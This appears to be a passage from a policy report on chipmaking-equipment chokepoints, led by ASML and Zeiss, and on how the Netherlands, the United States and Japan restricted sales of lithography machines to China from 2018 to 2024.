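Orders for AI chips have made Zeiss's capacity a pressing matter. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year, compared with the 44 it counted as sold in 2025. It planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent for 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028, to about 110. By October, demand was exceeding even these plans, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

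ASML is also shortening the time it takes to build a scanner from around 22 weeks to 15 or 16. That would let one assembly bay turn out 38 to 47 per cent more machines a year, but only if deliveries of optics rise to match.

Zeiss builds complete optical columns in only two places, Oberkochen in southern Germany and Wetzlar in Hesse, and is expanding both. In July 2026 it announced that the Oberkochen project would add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work (ZEISS, 2026). The building that opened that month, four years after construction began, contains offices, and the others will follow in stages. In Wetzlar, Zeiss broke ground in March 2023 on a factory of more than 12,000 square metres for lithography optics (ZEISS, 2023), and it was still building there in July 2026.

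Much of the increase for 2027 will therefore probably have to come from existing workshops. More floor space lets Zeiss work on more mirrors at once, but each mirror still takes the same number of months. For governments bargaining over exports, this means that ASML cannot quickly make up for lost machines elsewhere, and that while output is short, other customers will probably buy most of the machines that a refused licence keeps out of China.

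### ASML's size and its other suppliers

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025. It sold 327 lithography systems, 48 of them EUV and 279 DUV. Servicing and upgrading installed machines brought in €8.2 billion, a quarter of total sales. In October 2026 it forecast sales of €44–45 billion for the year, according to CNA's *ASML forecasts Q4 sales above expectations on AI chip demand* (2026). That would be growth of 35 to 38 per cent, and would already reach the bottom of the €44–60 billion range that ASML gave investors in 2024 for its possible 2030 sales.

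ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. Around 900 of them provide parts and modules for its products, and the rest meet its other needs. Suppliers account for roughly 80 per cent of the bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into a machine. Under a rule ASML calls "single sourcing, dual competence", it buys a part from one firm but tries to keep a second able to make it. The company says this is often uneconomic for EUV, where the parts are highly specialised and the quantities small.

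ASML assembles and tests machines or modules at its own factories in the Netherlands, Berlin, Connecticut, California, South Korea and Taiwan. It warns that it may have no alternative if a major disruption stops one of them.

ASML's two largest customers accounted for 38 per cent of its sales in 2025. Buyers that large would normally be able to press for lower prices, but ASML is reportedly planning to raise the price of standard EUV machines, to the annoyance of TSMC. This suggests that ASML's lack of competitors outweighs its customers' size.

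ASML has less of a monopoly on immersion machines. Nikon still makes them, and Canon sells dry DUV machines. The 193 nm light comes from a different type of laser, which both Cymer and Gigaphoton make. A fab that lost access to ASML's immersion machines could in principle turn to Nikon, but Nikon sells few and would need years to replace ASML's volume. Japan's government also controls exports of the more advanced models.

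### Other European equipment makers

Several other European firms have strong positions in narrower fields. In most of these fields a chipmaker can find a second supplier, but switching is slow because the fab has to adjust its process to the new tool and prove that yield has not fallen. This usually takes months and can take more than a year.

ASM International, the Dutch company that helped found ASML, leads in atomic layer deposition, with more than half of the market. This technique builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, which lets it coat the insides of very narrow gaps. The newest transistors, in which the switching electrode surrounds the channel, need many such films. Tokyo Electron and Kokusai Electric in Japan and Lam Research in the United States also make this equipment, so substitute machines exist for most films.

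Three firms make machines for bonding, which joins chips or whole wafers into stacks. AI processors sit next to stacks of memory chips, so demand for this equipment has grown with AI.

- BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi), in the Netherlands, leads in hybrid bonding of individual chips, which connects copper pads directly, without solder. The machine has to place each chip to within about 100 nm. ASMPT of Singapore and several South Korean firms offer alternatives. The American equipment maker Applied Materials bought 9 per cent of Besi in 2025 and develops the process with it.
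- EV Group, a private Austrian company, leads in bonding one whole wafer to another. Tokyo Electron is its main competitor.
- SUSS MicroTec, in Germany, makes equipment that fixes a wafer temporarily to a carrier, so that the fab can grind it thin enough to stack. EV Group and Tokyo Electron compete with it.

IMS Nanofabrication in Austria makes machines that write the pattern onto masks. Older machines draw with a single electron beam, which is very slow for the dense patterns on EUV masks. The IMS machine uses about 262,000 beams at once and finishes a mask in hours. Intel, its long-time owner, sold minority stakes to TSMC and the investment firm Bain Capital in 2023. NuFlare, a Japanese competitor, now also sells a multi-beam machine, so mask shops have an alternative, although IMS had a head start of several years. Zeiss sells an instrument, the subject of its *AIMS® EUV 3.0* (2026),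 that leading chipmakers use to check finished masks under EUV light.

The Swiss company VAT makes about three quarters of the vacuum valves in chip equipment. These valves seal the chambers in which deposition, etching and EUV exposure take place. Japanese and American firms make valves too, but equipment makers design VAT's models into their machines and would have to redesign and test each machine to switch suppliers. Switzerland is outside the EU and makes its own decisions on export licences.

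Imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, runs pilot lines that chipmakers, equipment makers and material suppliers share to develop processes years before production. It does not sell machines. It opened a high-NA laboratory with ASML in Veldhoven in 2024, and the two signed a five-year partnership in March 2025. The research complex in Albany, New York, does similar work on a narrower range of subjects. Losing access to imec would slow a company's development but not affect its current production.

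### What European firms and their customers need from elsewhere

Lithography is one of seven steps in making each layer of a chip, and American and Japanese firms supply most of the equipment for the others. Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron make most etching machines and lead in most kinds of deposition outside ASM International's speciality. KLA, in California, has more than half the market for equipment that inspects wafers and measures the results of each step. ASML competes with KLA and Applied Materials in inspection and measurement, but it covers only part of what a fab needs. A fab with every European machine it wanted would still need American or Japanese etching tools to make a chip.

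This limits what Europe and the United States can each do alone. American officials can stop a fab by withholding etching or inspection tools, but a Chinese company has some chance of replacing these at home, since Chinese firms already sell etching and deposition machines for many steps. Chinese firms are much further behind in lithography, which is why American governments have put so much effort into persuading the Dutch.

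Japan's strongest position is in the materials and equipment used alongside the scanner. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm make most of the world's photoresist and nearly all of the kind used with EUV light. Tokyo Electron makes almost every machine that coats EUV wafers with photoresist and develops them after exposure. Lasertec makes the machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. An EUV scanner is of little use without these products. Photoresist lasts only months, so fabs cannot stockpile much of it.

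Japan used this position in July 2019, when it tightened licensing of EUV photoresist and two other materials for Korean buyers during a dispute with South Korea over wartime labour. Samsung reportedly found photoresist in Belgium, where JSR runs a plant with imec, and the big Korean fabs kept working. The Korean government also began to pay for domestic substitutes. The episode was mild because Japan went on granting licences, but it suggests that a company's overseas plants can weaken its own government's controls.

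European machine builders need magnets from China. The motors that move the mask and the wafer use strong permanent magnets containing rare earths, a group of metals that China mines and above all refines. China makes about nine tenths of these magnets. German and Japanese firms also make them, but they rely heavily on Chinese dysprosium and terbium, two of the metals that keep a magnet strong when it gets hot. ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions in early 2024, with a focus on magnets. China tightened its controls in 2025, and ASML reported no material effect on its customers by the end of that year. ASML builds only a few hundred machines a year, so a stock of magnets probably lasts it much longer than it would last a car manufacturer. A long stoppage would still hurt ASML, because its suppliers need magnets and other rare-earth products for their own equipment.

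### How long replacement would take

The table lists the main chokepoints in both directions. The times are rough estimates, not published figures. The EUV estimates are based on the industry's history. ASML took fourteen years from joining the American consortium to reach its first production machine, and Nikon never reached that stage. For equipment with several makers, the estimates reflect the time a fab needs to test and approve a different tool, plus some time for the other maker to expand. All the estimates assume that the buyer can still deal with the remaining suppliers. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to supply a buyer, it would have to develop its own version, which would take much longer for most rows.

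| Chokepoint | Holder | Substitutes | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) | None on sale; China has built a prototype | 10 years or more |
| EUV optics | Zeiss (Germany) | None | 10 years or more |
| EUV light source | ASML's Cymer (United States) | None in production; Gigaphoton (Japan) developed one | 5–10 years |
| Laser for the EUV source | Trumpf (Germany) | None approved for ASML's machines; Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) has built similar lasers | 3–7 years |
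| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML | Nikon (Japan), in small numbers | 1–2 years for a few machines, 5 or more for ASML's volume |
| Atomic layer deposition | ASM International (Netherlands) | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai Electric (Japan), Lam Research (United States) | 1–2 years |
| Hybrid bonding of chips | Besi (Netherlands) | ASMPT (Singapore), South Korean firms | 1–3 years |
| Wafer bonding | EV Group (Austria), SUSS (Germany) | Each other, Tokyo Electron | 1–2 years |
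| Multi-beam mask writers | IMS Nanofabrication (Austria) | NuFlare (Japan) | 1–3 years |
| Vacuum valves | VAT (Switzerland) | Japanese and American makers | 1–2 years |
| Shared process research | Imec (Belgium) | Albany (United States), in part | Several years |
| Etching and most deposition | Lam Research, Applied Materials (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | One another; Chinese firms for many steps | 1–3 years |
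| Wafer inspection | KLA (United States) | Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech (Japan), ASML, each in part | 3–5 years |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm (Japan) | One another; few makers outside Japan | 1–3 years |
| Coating and developing machines for EUV | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | None at similar scale | 3–5 years |
| EUV mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) | KLA's machines, which use other methods | 3–5 years |
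| Rare-earth magnets | Chinese producers | Japanese and German makers, which partly rely on Chinese metals | 3–5 years or more |

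## The first Dutch limits on sales to China, 2018–2023

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines became a government concern in 2018, when a Chinese chipmaker ordered one. The Netherlands eventually stopped that sale, and in 2023 it also restricted sales of ASML's best immersion machines. Both decisions followed American requests, although the United States had little legal power to force either.

### The EUV order from China

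The Dutch government at first allowed the EUV sale, granting ASML a licence in 2018. ASML has never named the customer, but Nikkei and other news organisations identified it as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The machine cost about $150 million. ASML needed the licence because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries to control exports of arms and dual-use goods. Its control list includes lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, and the EU copies that list into its own.

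American officials began working against the sale the same year. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relied on unnamed officials, describes at least four rounds of talks. Dutch and American defence officials met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited the Netherlands and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale with Dutch officials. Rutte also received an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

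The licence had expired unused on 30 June, between the two visits. ASML had applied for a new one, and the Dutch authorities normally consider a renewal within eight weeks, in this case by 25 August. Rutte received the intelligence report 18 days into that period, and his government did not grant a licence before it ended. The application was still open in January 2020, when American officials were pressing the Dutch government to refuse it and Chinese officials were pressing for approval, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). By leaving it open, the government avoided a formal refusal that Beijing could have protested against.

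ASML never shipped the machine. The government had found the sale acceptable a year earlier, and nothing publicly known about the machine or the customer had changed since, so American pressure is the most likely explanation for the reversal. The intelligence report may also have persuaded Rutte on the merits, but its contents are secret. In 2026 a Dutch member of parliament asked Sjoerdsma, by then the trade minister, about reports that American officials feared EUV technology had reached China anyway (Sjoerdsma 2026).

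### Why Washington had to persuade

American officials would have preferred to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine to see whether it could do so under the de minimis rule, but one of Reuters' sources said the machine's American content was below the 25 per cent threshold, even though ASML had promised in 1999 to buy most of the components from American suppliers.

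The foreign direct product rule did not help either, because no version of it yet covered chipmaking equipment. By November 2019 the Commerce Department was considering lowering the de minimis threshold for some cases, but it had not done so in time for the dispute.

The United States controlled the export of American parts to the Netherlands. In 2019 a senior US official told Dutch diplomats that "good allies do not sell this type ...", and that ASML depended on American components whose export Washington could restrict. CEPA, a Washington research institute, calls this a thinly disguised threat. Carrying it out would have hurt American chipmakers too, but the Dutch government had little to gain by finding out whether Washington would do it. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, later told analysts that the restriction had not hurt the business because demand from other customers was so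 high. ASML also kept selling older machines to China and expected those sales to grow in 2020.

### From EUV to immersion machines

On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted its own framework for deciding on exports of chip technology. It has three aims, according to a letter to parliament from the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022):

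- to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction;
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

The framework guided officials on licence applications. It did not add machines to the list of those that needed a licence, so ASML could still sell any immersion machine to China without one.

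The Biden administration, which took office a month later, wanted to change that. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official American advisory body, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan normally refuse licences to export EUV and immersion machines to China. It argued that this would slow Chinese production of 7 nm and 5 nm chips and constrain production of all chips at or below 16 nm, partly because Chinese firms could no longer repair or replace the machines they had.

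Bloomberg reported in July 2022 that Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, had asked Schreinemacher on 1 June to stop sales of the older DUV machines. When a member of parliament asked whether this was true, Schreinemacher declined to discuss a confidential conversation (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over de nieuwe Amerikaanse wet*, 2022). She agreed that economic motives might lie behind the proposed ban and said the cabinet took them into account. She also said that the European Commission could not negotiate on the Netherlands' behalf because export control is a national power.

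### The American rules of 7 October 2022

While these talks continued, the United States restricted its own exports. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers AI chips and supercomputers as well as chipmaking equipment. For equipment it had three main parts:

1. BIS added certain equipment for advanced chips to its control list and required a licence for any delivery to China. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, by a Washington think tank, counts 11 types and argues that none had a foreign substitute.
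2. For Chinese fabs that made advanced chips, BIS required a licence for every item under US export law, including ordinary equipment, if the seller knew where it was going. The rule counted logic chips (processors) at 16 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and NAND, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.
3. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to support production of such chips in China, even with foreign machines outside US export law. Support included shipping and servicing.

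BIS would normally refuse applications for Chinese-owned fabs, a policy called a presumption of denial. It would decide case by case on fabs in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, and it soon gave Taiwanese and South Korean companies one-year permissions. SMIC's 14 nm plants, for example, could expect a refusal for any American equipment, while its 28 nm plants could still buy general-purpose machines but not the 11 types for advanced chips.

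BIS expected the new equipment entry to produce only about 50 extra applications a year, against 1,600 for the controls on chips and computers. The equipment figure was low because few companies make or buy the equipment, and because a company that expects a refusal often does not apply.

BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced AI chips made in Taiwan with American tools, but not to foreign chipmaking machines. According to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, the White House chose to press allies for their own restrictions instead. A Dutch scanner with too little controlled American content therefore remained outside US export law, although Americans at ASML needed a licence to help deliver it to an advanced Chinese fab.

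### Why the United States moved first

CSIS gives two reasons why the US administration acted before the allies had agreed. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and the administration wanted to show the allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. BIS called its controls unilateral and promised to replace them if an international export-control body adopted similar ones.

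Acting before its allies put pressure on the United States. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA gave up sales in China that their Japanese and Dutch competitors were free to take. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Few foreign firms had reason to spend billions competing with a dominant American product before the rules, but afterwards they could hope to win the whole Chinese market and might later use that income to challenge American firms elsewhere. The United States could then have lost revenue and strengthened its competitors without slowing China for long.

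The rules also put pressure on the Dutch. Schreinemacher told parliament in December 2022 that they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through American subsidiaries and American staff. Her government spent much of its effort on clarifying what those employees could do. An advanced Chinese fab without American etching and inspection machines also had less use for new Dutch scanners. By January 2023, CEPA reports, American officials had threatened to bar holdouts from selling China any equipment that contained even a trace of American technology. That would have replaced Dutch decisions about these exports with American ones.

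### The understanding of January 2023

The Dutch government at first resisted in public. Schreinemacher said the Netherlands did not want to copy the American measures. Micky Adriaansens, the economics minister, said the country had its own economic interests and wanted something substantial in return. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's sales, and CEPA put the possible loss from a ban on older machines at up to $1.9 billion. Wennink argued that a ban would bring no security benefit, because China already had the chips it needed for military use. He also complained that American companies had taken over ASML's sales in China after 2019. No American company makes scanners, so he probably meant that Chinese customers had spent the money on other equipment.

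On 12 December 2022 the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to restrict exports to China. Eight days later Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, told parliament in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2022) that no change of policy was under way at that moment. Their wording left open whether officials had already settled the main points. On 17 January 2023 Rutte met President Biden at the White House and spoke of gradual progress. He also consulted the German and French governments, since a Dutch restriction would affect Zeiss and Trumpf as well.

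Fortune (2023) reported that on 27 January the White House confirmed that Dutch and Japanese officials were in Washington for talks led by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The three governments reached their understanding at about that time but published no text. Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal" because details were still open. People with knowledge of the talks told CSIS that the allies would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the American equipment it could no longer buy.

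The Dutch and the Japanese shared the American fear that competitors would take over any market they left. Nikon could have sold its own immersion machines if the Netherlands alone had restricted them, and ASM International could have taken orders away from Tokyo Electron if Japan alone had restricted deposition equipment. A joint commitment reduced that risk for all three countries. The United States also added Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading maker of lithography machines, to the Entity List in December 2022. CSIS thinks this probably helped to win over the allies, since it made it harder for a Chinese competitor to fill the gap.

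China's foreign ministry had asked the allies to resist, appealing to "the relevant countries" to protect the multilateral trading system and their own long-term interests. Keeping the allies' promises secret was probably meant to lower the risk of Chinese retaliation. As a result, nobody outside the governments can check how closely the later Dutch and Japanese rules match those promises.

### Schreinemacher's letter to parliament

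On 8 March 2023 Schreinemacher announced the Dutch controls in a letter, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She did not mention China, Japan or the United States. She repeated the aims of the 2020 framework, but dropped the reference to Western standards and added a reference to the long term to the aim on dependencies. She wrote that the cabinet had concluded from technological developments that it needed additional controls, and that its talks with international partners supported this conclusion.

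The letter also explains why the Netherlands acted on its own. The cabinet preferred to extend the Wassenaar list, which would have bound all member countries, and planned to submit proposals. But the arrangement's members decide by consensus, Russia is one of them, and Schreinemacher thought agreement unlikely. The government therefore used Article 9 of the EU regulation on dual-use items, which lets a member state control additional goods on grounds of public security or human rights. Other member states can then adopt the same control under Article 10. None had done so before, and Schreinemacher expected few to follow quickly, because hardly any of them make such equipment.

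The Dutch used Article 9, not Article 4 as CSIS had expected. Article 4 covers items connected with weapons of mass destruction, and CSIS thought that BIS had stressed Chinese nuclear weapons and missiles partly to help the Dutch rely on it. Article 9 is broader and does not require that connection. A ministerial order was enough, which suited a coalition with a thin majority. ASML had expected that parliament would have to pass a new law.

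ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), published the same day, that it expected no material effect on its finances. The controls would cover only its most advanced immersion machines, and it had more orders than it could fill.

China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told a Dutch newspaper on 20 March that there would be consequences and that "China won't just swallow this". A month later, in *China*, Schreinemacher (2023) replied that the ambassador was responsible for his own words. She mentioned that trade between the two countries had been worth €73 billion in 2021, and said the Dutch would keep explaining their reasons to Chinese officials.

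### The Dutch threshold

The Dutch government published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* in the Staatscourant, its official gazette, on 30 June 2023, and the order took effect on 1 September. It covers six kinds of equipment that the EU list left out, including lithography machines that meet criteria for both resolution and overlay.

The EU list already covered lithography machines that could print features of 45 nm or less, but the Official Journal of the European Union (2022) set k1 in the Rayleigh formula at 0.35. With that value, an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 scores 193 × 0.35 / 1.35 = 50 nm and needs no licence, although it can actually print 38 nm. The Dutch order separated immersion machines from dry ones without mentioning water, by keeping the 45 nm limit and lowering k1 to 0.25. This brings the immersion machine's score down to 35.7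 nm, within the limit, while a dry machine would score 48.3 nm even at its maximum aperture of 1.

This test alone would have caught almost every immersion machine on the market. The second test limits the controls to machines with a dedicated chuck overlay (the figure for a single machine) of 1.50 nm or less. That includes ASML's NXT:2000i, at 1.4 nm, and its successors, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Flaherty, in *ASML sees export controls on latest DUV lithography equipment*, gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:2000i when it is used with other machines, and by that measure it would have needed no licence.

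The threshold did not cover the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which ASML could ship without a Dutch licence until September 2024, as Verdict reported. Schreinemacher defended the narrow scope as "surgical". In answers to the Tweede Kamer that spring, she said the cabinet would consider further measures if exports of more common technology harmed security, but would take into account the need for a level playing field for Dutch companies.

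The other five kinds of equipment are EUV pellicles (thin membranes that protect the mask from dust), machines for making them, and three types of deposition equipment, including one for atomic layer deposition. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* noted that ASM International would need licences too. The order also covers related software, technology and specially designed parts. ASML therefore needed a licence to send a specially designed spare part for an NXT:2000i already in China.

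### How Dutch licensing works

The order applies to every destination outside the EU, so ASML needs a licence to ship an NXT:2000i to Taiwan or the United States as well as to China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the measure country-neutral. But officials consider the buyer, the use and the country when deciding on a licence, and Bits&Chips reported that the industry expected them to refuse Chinese customers. The neutral wording made the measure easier to defend to China while still letting the government treat countries differently.

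An exporter must name the recipient and the end user. Customs officials can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, or withdraw it because of false information, a breach of conditions, or foreign and security policy.

The government expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards. It estimated that the initial paperwork would cost the companies €188,000 to €334,000 in total. This excludes lost sales, and a refusal for a single machine would cost ASML tens of millions of euros.

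### Japan's list of 23 items

Japan announced its controls in March 2023 and applied them from July, two months before the Dutch controls took effect. Its list has 23 types of equipment, including machines for advanced lithography, cleaning, etching, deposition, heat treatment and mask inspection, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. The list is longer than the Dutch one mainly because Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, Screen and Nikon make many more kinds of equipment than Dutch firms do.

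| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | July 2023 | September 2023 |
| Equipment on the list | 11 types for advanced chips | 23 types | 6 types |
| Destinations | China | All | All outside the EU |
| Main reason given | Chinese military modernisation, including nuclear weapons, and human rights | Peace and security | Public security |

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said Japan had no particular country in mind and expected little effect on the earnings of Japanese companies. Days after the announcement, the foreign minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, visited Beijing. His Chinese counterpart, Qin Gang, reminded him that the United States had once held back Japan's chip industry, and warned that a blockade would only make China more determined to become self-sufficient.

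### The withdrawn licences

After the Dutch order, ASML obtained licences to keep shipping restricted machines to China until the end of 2023, and Chinese chipmakers used the time to stock up. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, published on 1 January 2024, reported that the Dutch government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines. The decision affected a small number of customers in China, and ASML expected no material effect on its results for 2023.

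Bloomberg reported that, weeks before the licences were due to expire, American officials had asked ASML to cancel some of these shipments. Capital Brief's summary of the report, *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports*, mentions licences for three machines and an unknown number of cancelled orders. This account is compatible with ASML's, since the Americans may have approached both the company and the Dutch government. Formal withdrawal of the licences would also have helped ASML justify the missed deliveries to its customers.

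A member of parliament asked whether the United States had requested the withdrawal and what it had offered in return. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, the new trade minister, declined to answer either question, saying only that the Netherlands talked regularly with its allies in Europe, America and Asia, and that the government could review an earlier decision on a licence (Van Leeuwen 2024, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). He disclosed that the government had granted a few licences for China since September. He insisted that the Netherlands had introduced the requirement independently, and pointed out that Dutch military intelligence had reported Chinese interest in Dutch lithography in 2021 and 2022.

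The Dutch government could have withdrawn the licence on its own initiative, but the timing makes this unlikely. It had approved the shipments only months before, and they would have ended within weeks anyway. It gave no sign that the customers or the machines had changed. The United States had a stronger reason to stop the shipments, because each machine that arrived before the deadline could work in a Chinese fab for many years.

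### What each government gained and gave up

The United States gained Dutch controls on the best immersion machines and Japanese controls on much of the equipment that American companies could no longer sell to China, but it had wanted more. The 2021 commission had recommended covering all immersion machines, and CSIS had inferred from the American rules that the January understanding covered them all. The Dutch limit was considerably narrower, and Reuters reported at the time that the US was not satisfied with it. In October 2023, BIS extended its own rules to some of the older machines at a limited number of advanced Chinese fabs.

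The Dutch gave up future sales of ASML's newest immersion machines to most Chinese customers and accepted a risk of retaliation. In exchange, Japan restricted exports by Nikon and Tokyo Electron at about the same time, and the Dutch government kept the formal decision on the newest immersion machines. If the Americans also offered the substantial return that Adriaansens had asked for, neither government has made it public. Dutch losses were modest while ASML could sell its machines elsewhere. By the spring of 2023, China had also directed its response mainly at the United States, with a complaint at the World Trade Organization and a security review of the American memory maker Micron.

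Japan made a similar bargain, although its controls covered more products. China's warnings did not prevent any of the new rules, but because the rules were slow to take effect, Chinese chipmakers had almost a year between the January understanding and the end of the licences.

### Dutch judgment and American pressure

Dutch ministers have always described these decisions as their own. The best evidence that they were is the 2020 framework, which the cabinet adopted almost two years before the American rules, and the warnings from military intelligence. The Dutch also chose a much narrower limit than the Americans wanted, which a government simply following instructions would not have done. One of their three aims, preserving technological leadership, gave them their own reason to keep the newest machines from future competitors.

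But the framework was in force for more than two years without leading to a licence requirement for any immersion machine. The cabinet announced one only after Graves's reported request, the October rules and the talks in Washington. The EUV licence and the licences for 2023 follow the same pattern, in which the Dutch approved the exports and changed course after the Americans objected. In January 2025 Dick Schoof, then prime minister, told Bloomberg that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", and added that the two countries were aligned on China (*Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

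A government can come to share an ally's view of a risk after hearing its intelligence and still act sooner than it would have alone. American pressure probably determined whether and when the Dutch restricted immersion machines. The Dutch exercised their own judgment mainly in setting the limit at 1.50 nm, which kept the older models on sale.

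## Who licenses the older immersion machines, 2023–2025

The Dutch licence requirement of September 2023 did not cover two older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so ASML could still sell them to any fab in China. These machines can make advanced chips with multiple patterning. In October 2023 the United States brought some of these sales under its own law. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing by adopting the American limit.

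### A threshold of zero

ASML's older immersion machines evidently contained too little controlled American content to cross the usual 25 per cent de minimis threshold for US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) removed this threshold for immersion machines with a dedicated chuck overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm, if the buyer would use them to develop or produce advanced-node chips. From 17 November 2023, any controlled American content was enough to bring such a sale under US law.

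The lower end of this band was the Dutch limit of 1.50 nm. Machines at or below that limit already needed a Dutch licence, so BIS did not change the threshold for the NXT:2000i and its successors. BIS also wrote an exception into section 734.4(a)(3) of its regulations, under which the zero threshold does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has the same kind of machine on its own control list. The exception did not yet help ASML, because the Dutch list did not cover machines above 1.50 nm.

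Many companies commenting on the 2022 rules had warned BIS that controls without allied support would encourage foreign firms to design American parts out of their products. A threshold of zero made such redesigns much harder, because a scanner maker would have to replace every controlled American part. Other commenters wanted BIS to wait for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. BIS answered that the matter was too urgent to wait and that it expected the arrangement to adopt the controls later.

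The zero threshold covered only advanced-node production, so a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips could still buy an NXT:1980i without any licence. But the seller had to know what the fab made. For equipment already under US law, BIS also required a licence when the seller could not find out whether a Chinese plant's chips were advanced. BIS said the rules would affect Chinese companies less if they were open about their production.

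### The reaction in the Dutch parliament

Dutch members of parliament questioned Schreinemacher about the American rule on 24 October 2023, a week after its announcement. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Vragen Amhaouch*, the Christian Democrat Amhaouch asked whether a single American screw in a Dutch product now allowed the United States to stop its export. He exaggerated, since the rule counts only controlled content, but he was right that the 25 per cent minimum no longer applied. Schreinemacher replied that the change concerned a few specific models and a few destinations.

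She said that the American government had informed her government only in outline, and that officials were still studying the details. The two countries had made different security analyses, and the Americans were free to act on theirs. When Amhaouch asked twice whether the Netherlands had objected, she would not disclose what the government said in diplomatic talks.

Two other members wanted a firmer response. Hammelburg, of the liberal party D66, asked for countermeasures, saying the Americans had gone well beyond what the allies had agreed. Schreinemacher said that the EU's instrument against economic coercion did not apply because there was no coercion, and that she would not want to use it anyway. Koekkoek, of the pro-European party Volt, argued that dropping the minimum showed a commercial motive and that the Netherlands should dispute American jurisdiction. Schreinemacher replied that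 nothing in the talks pointed to such a motive. A year earlier she had accepted that economic motives might lie behind the American request to stop sales of older machines.

Amhaouch also complained that the arrangement was one-sided, because American companies do not ask the Dutch government or the European Commission before they export to China. Schreinemacher answered that American law applied because ASML had an American site and used American parts, and that the Netherlands did not want extraterritorial rules of its own. Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers question new US export restrictions on ASML chip machine* (2023) reported that the cabinet was not opposed to the American rules. Schreinemacher would have preferred a European approach, but other EU governments were reluctant to move export control to the European level, so she had little to offer beyond more talks.

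### The Dutch government takes over the licensing

The United States kept pressing the Netherlands for further restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*. On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, who had become trade minister that summer, added the older machines to the Dutch export control list. Her order, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), took effect on 7 September and covers immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, the same range BIS had chosen.

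The updated Dutch licence requirement met the condition in section 734.4(a)(3). ASML said in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that it would now apply to the Dutch government, instead of the American one, for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. That description was fair for sales to advanced Chinese fabs, because those sales had needed a licence since November 2023.

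For other sales the Dutch order was stricter than the American rule. It applied to all buyers outside the EU, so ASML also needed a licence to sell to a Chinese maker of 28 nm chips or to TSMC in Taiwan. The government expected nine applications at the start and five a year afterwards. One licence can cover several shipments, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zeedijk* (2024), so these figures don't show how many machines were involved.

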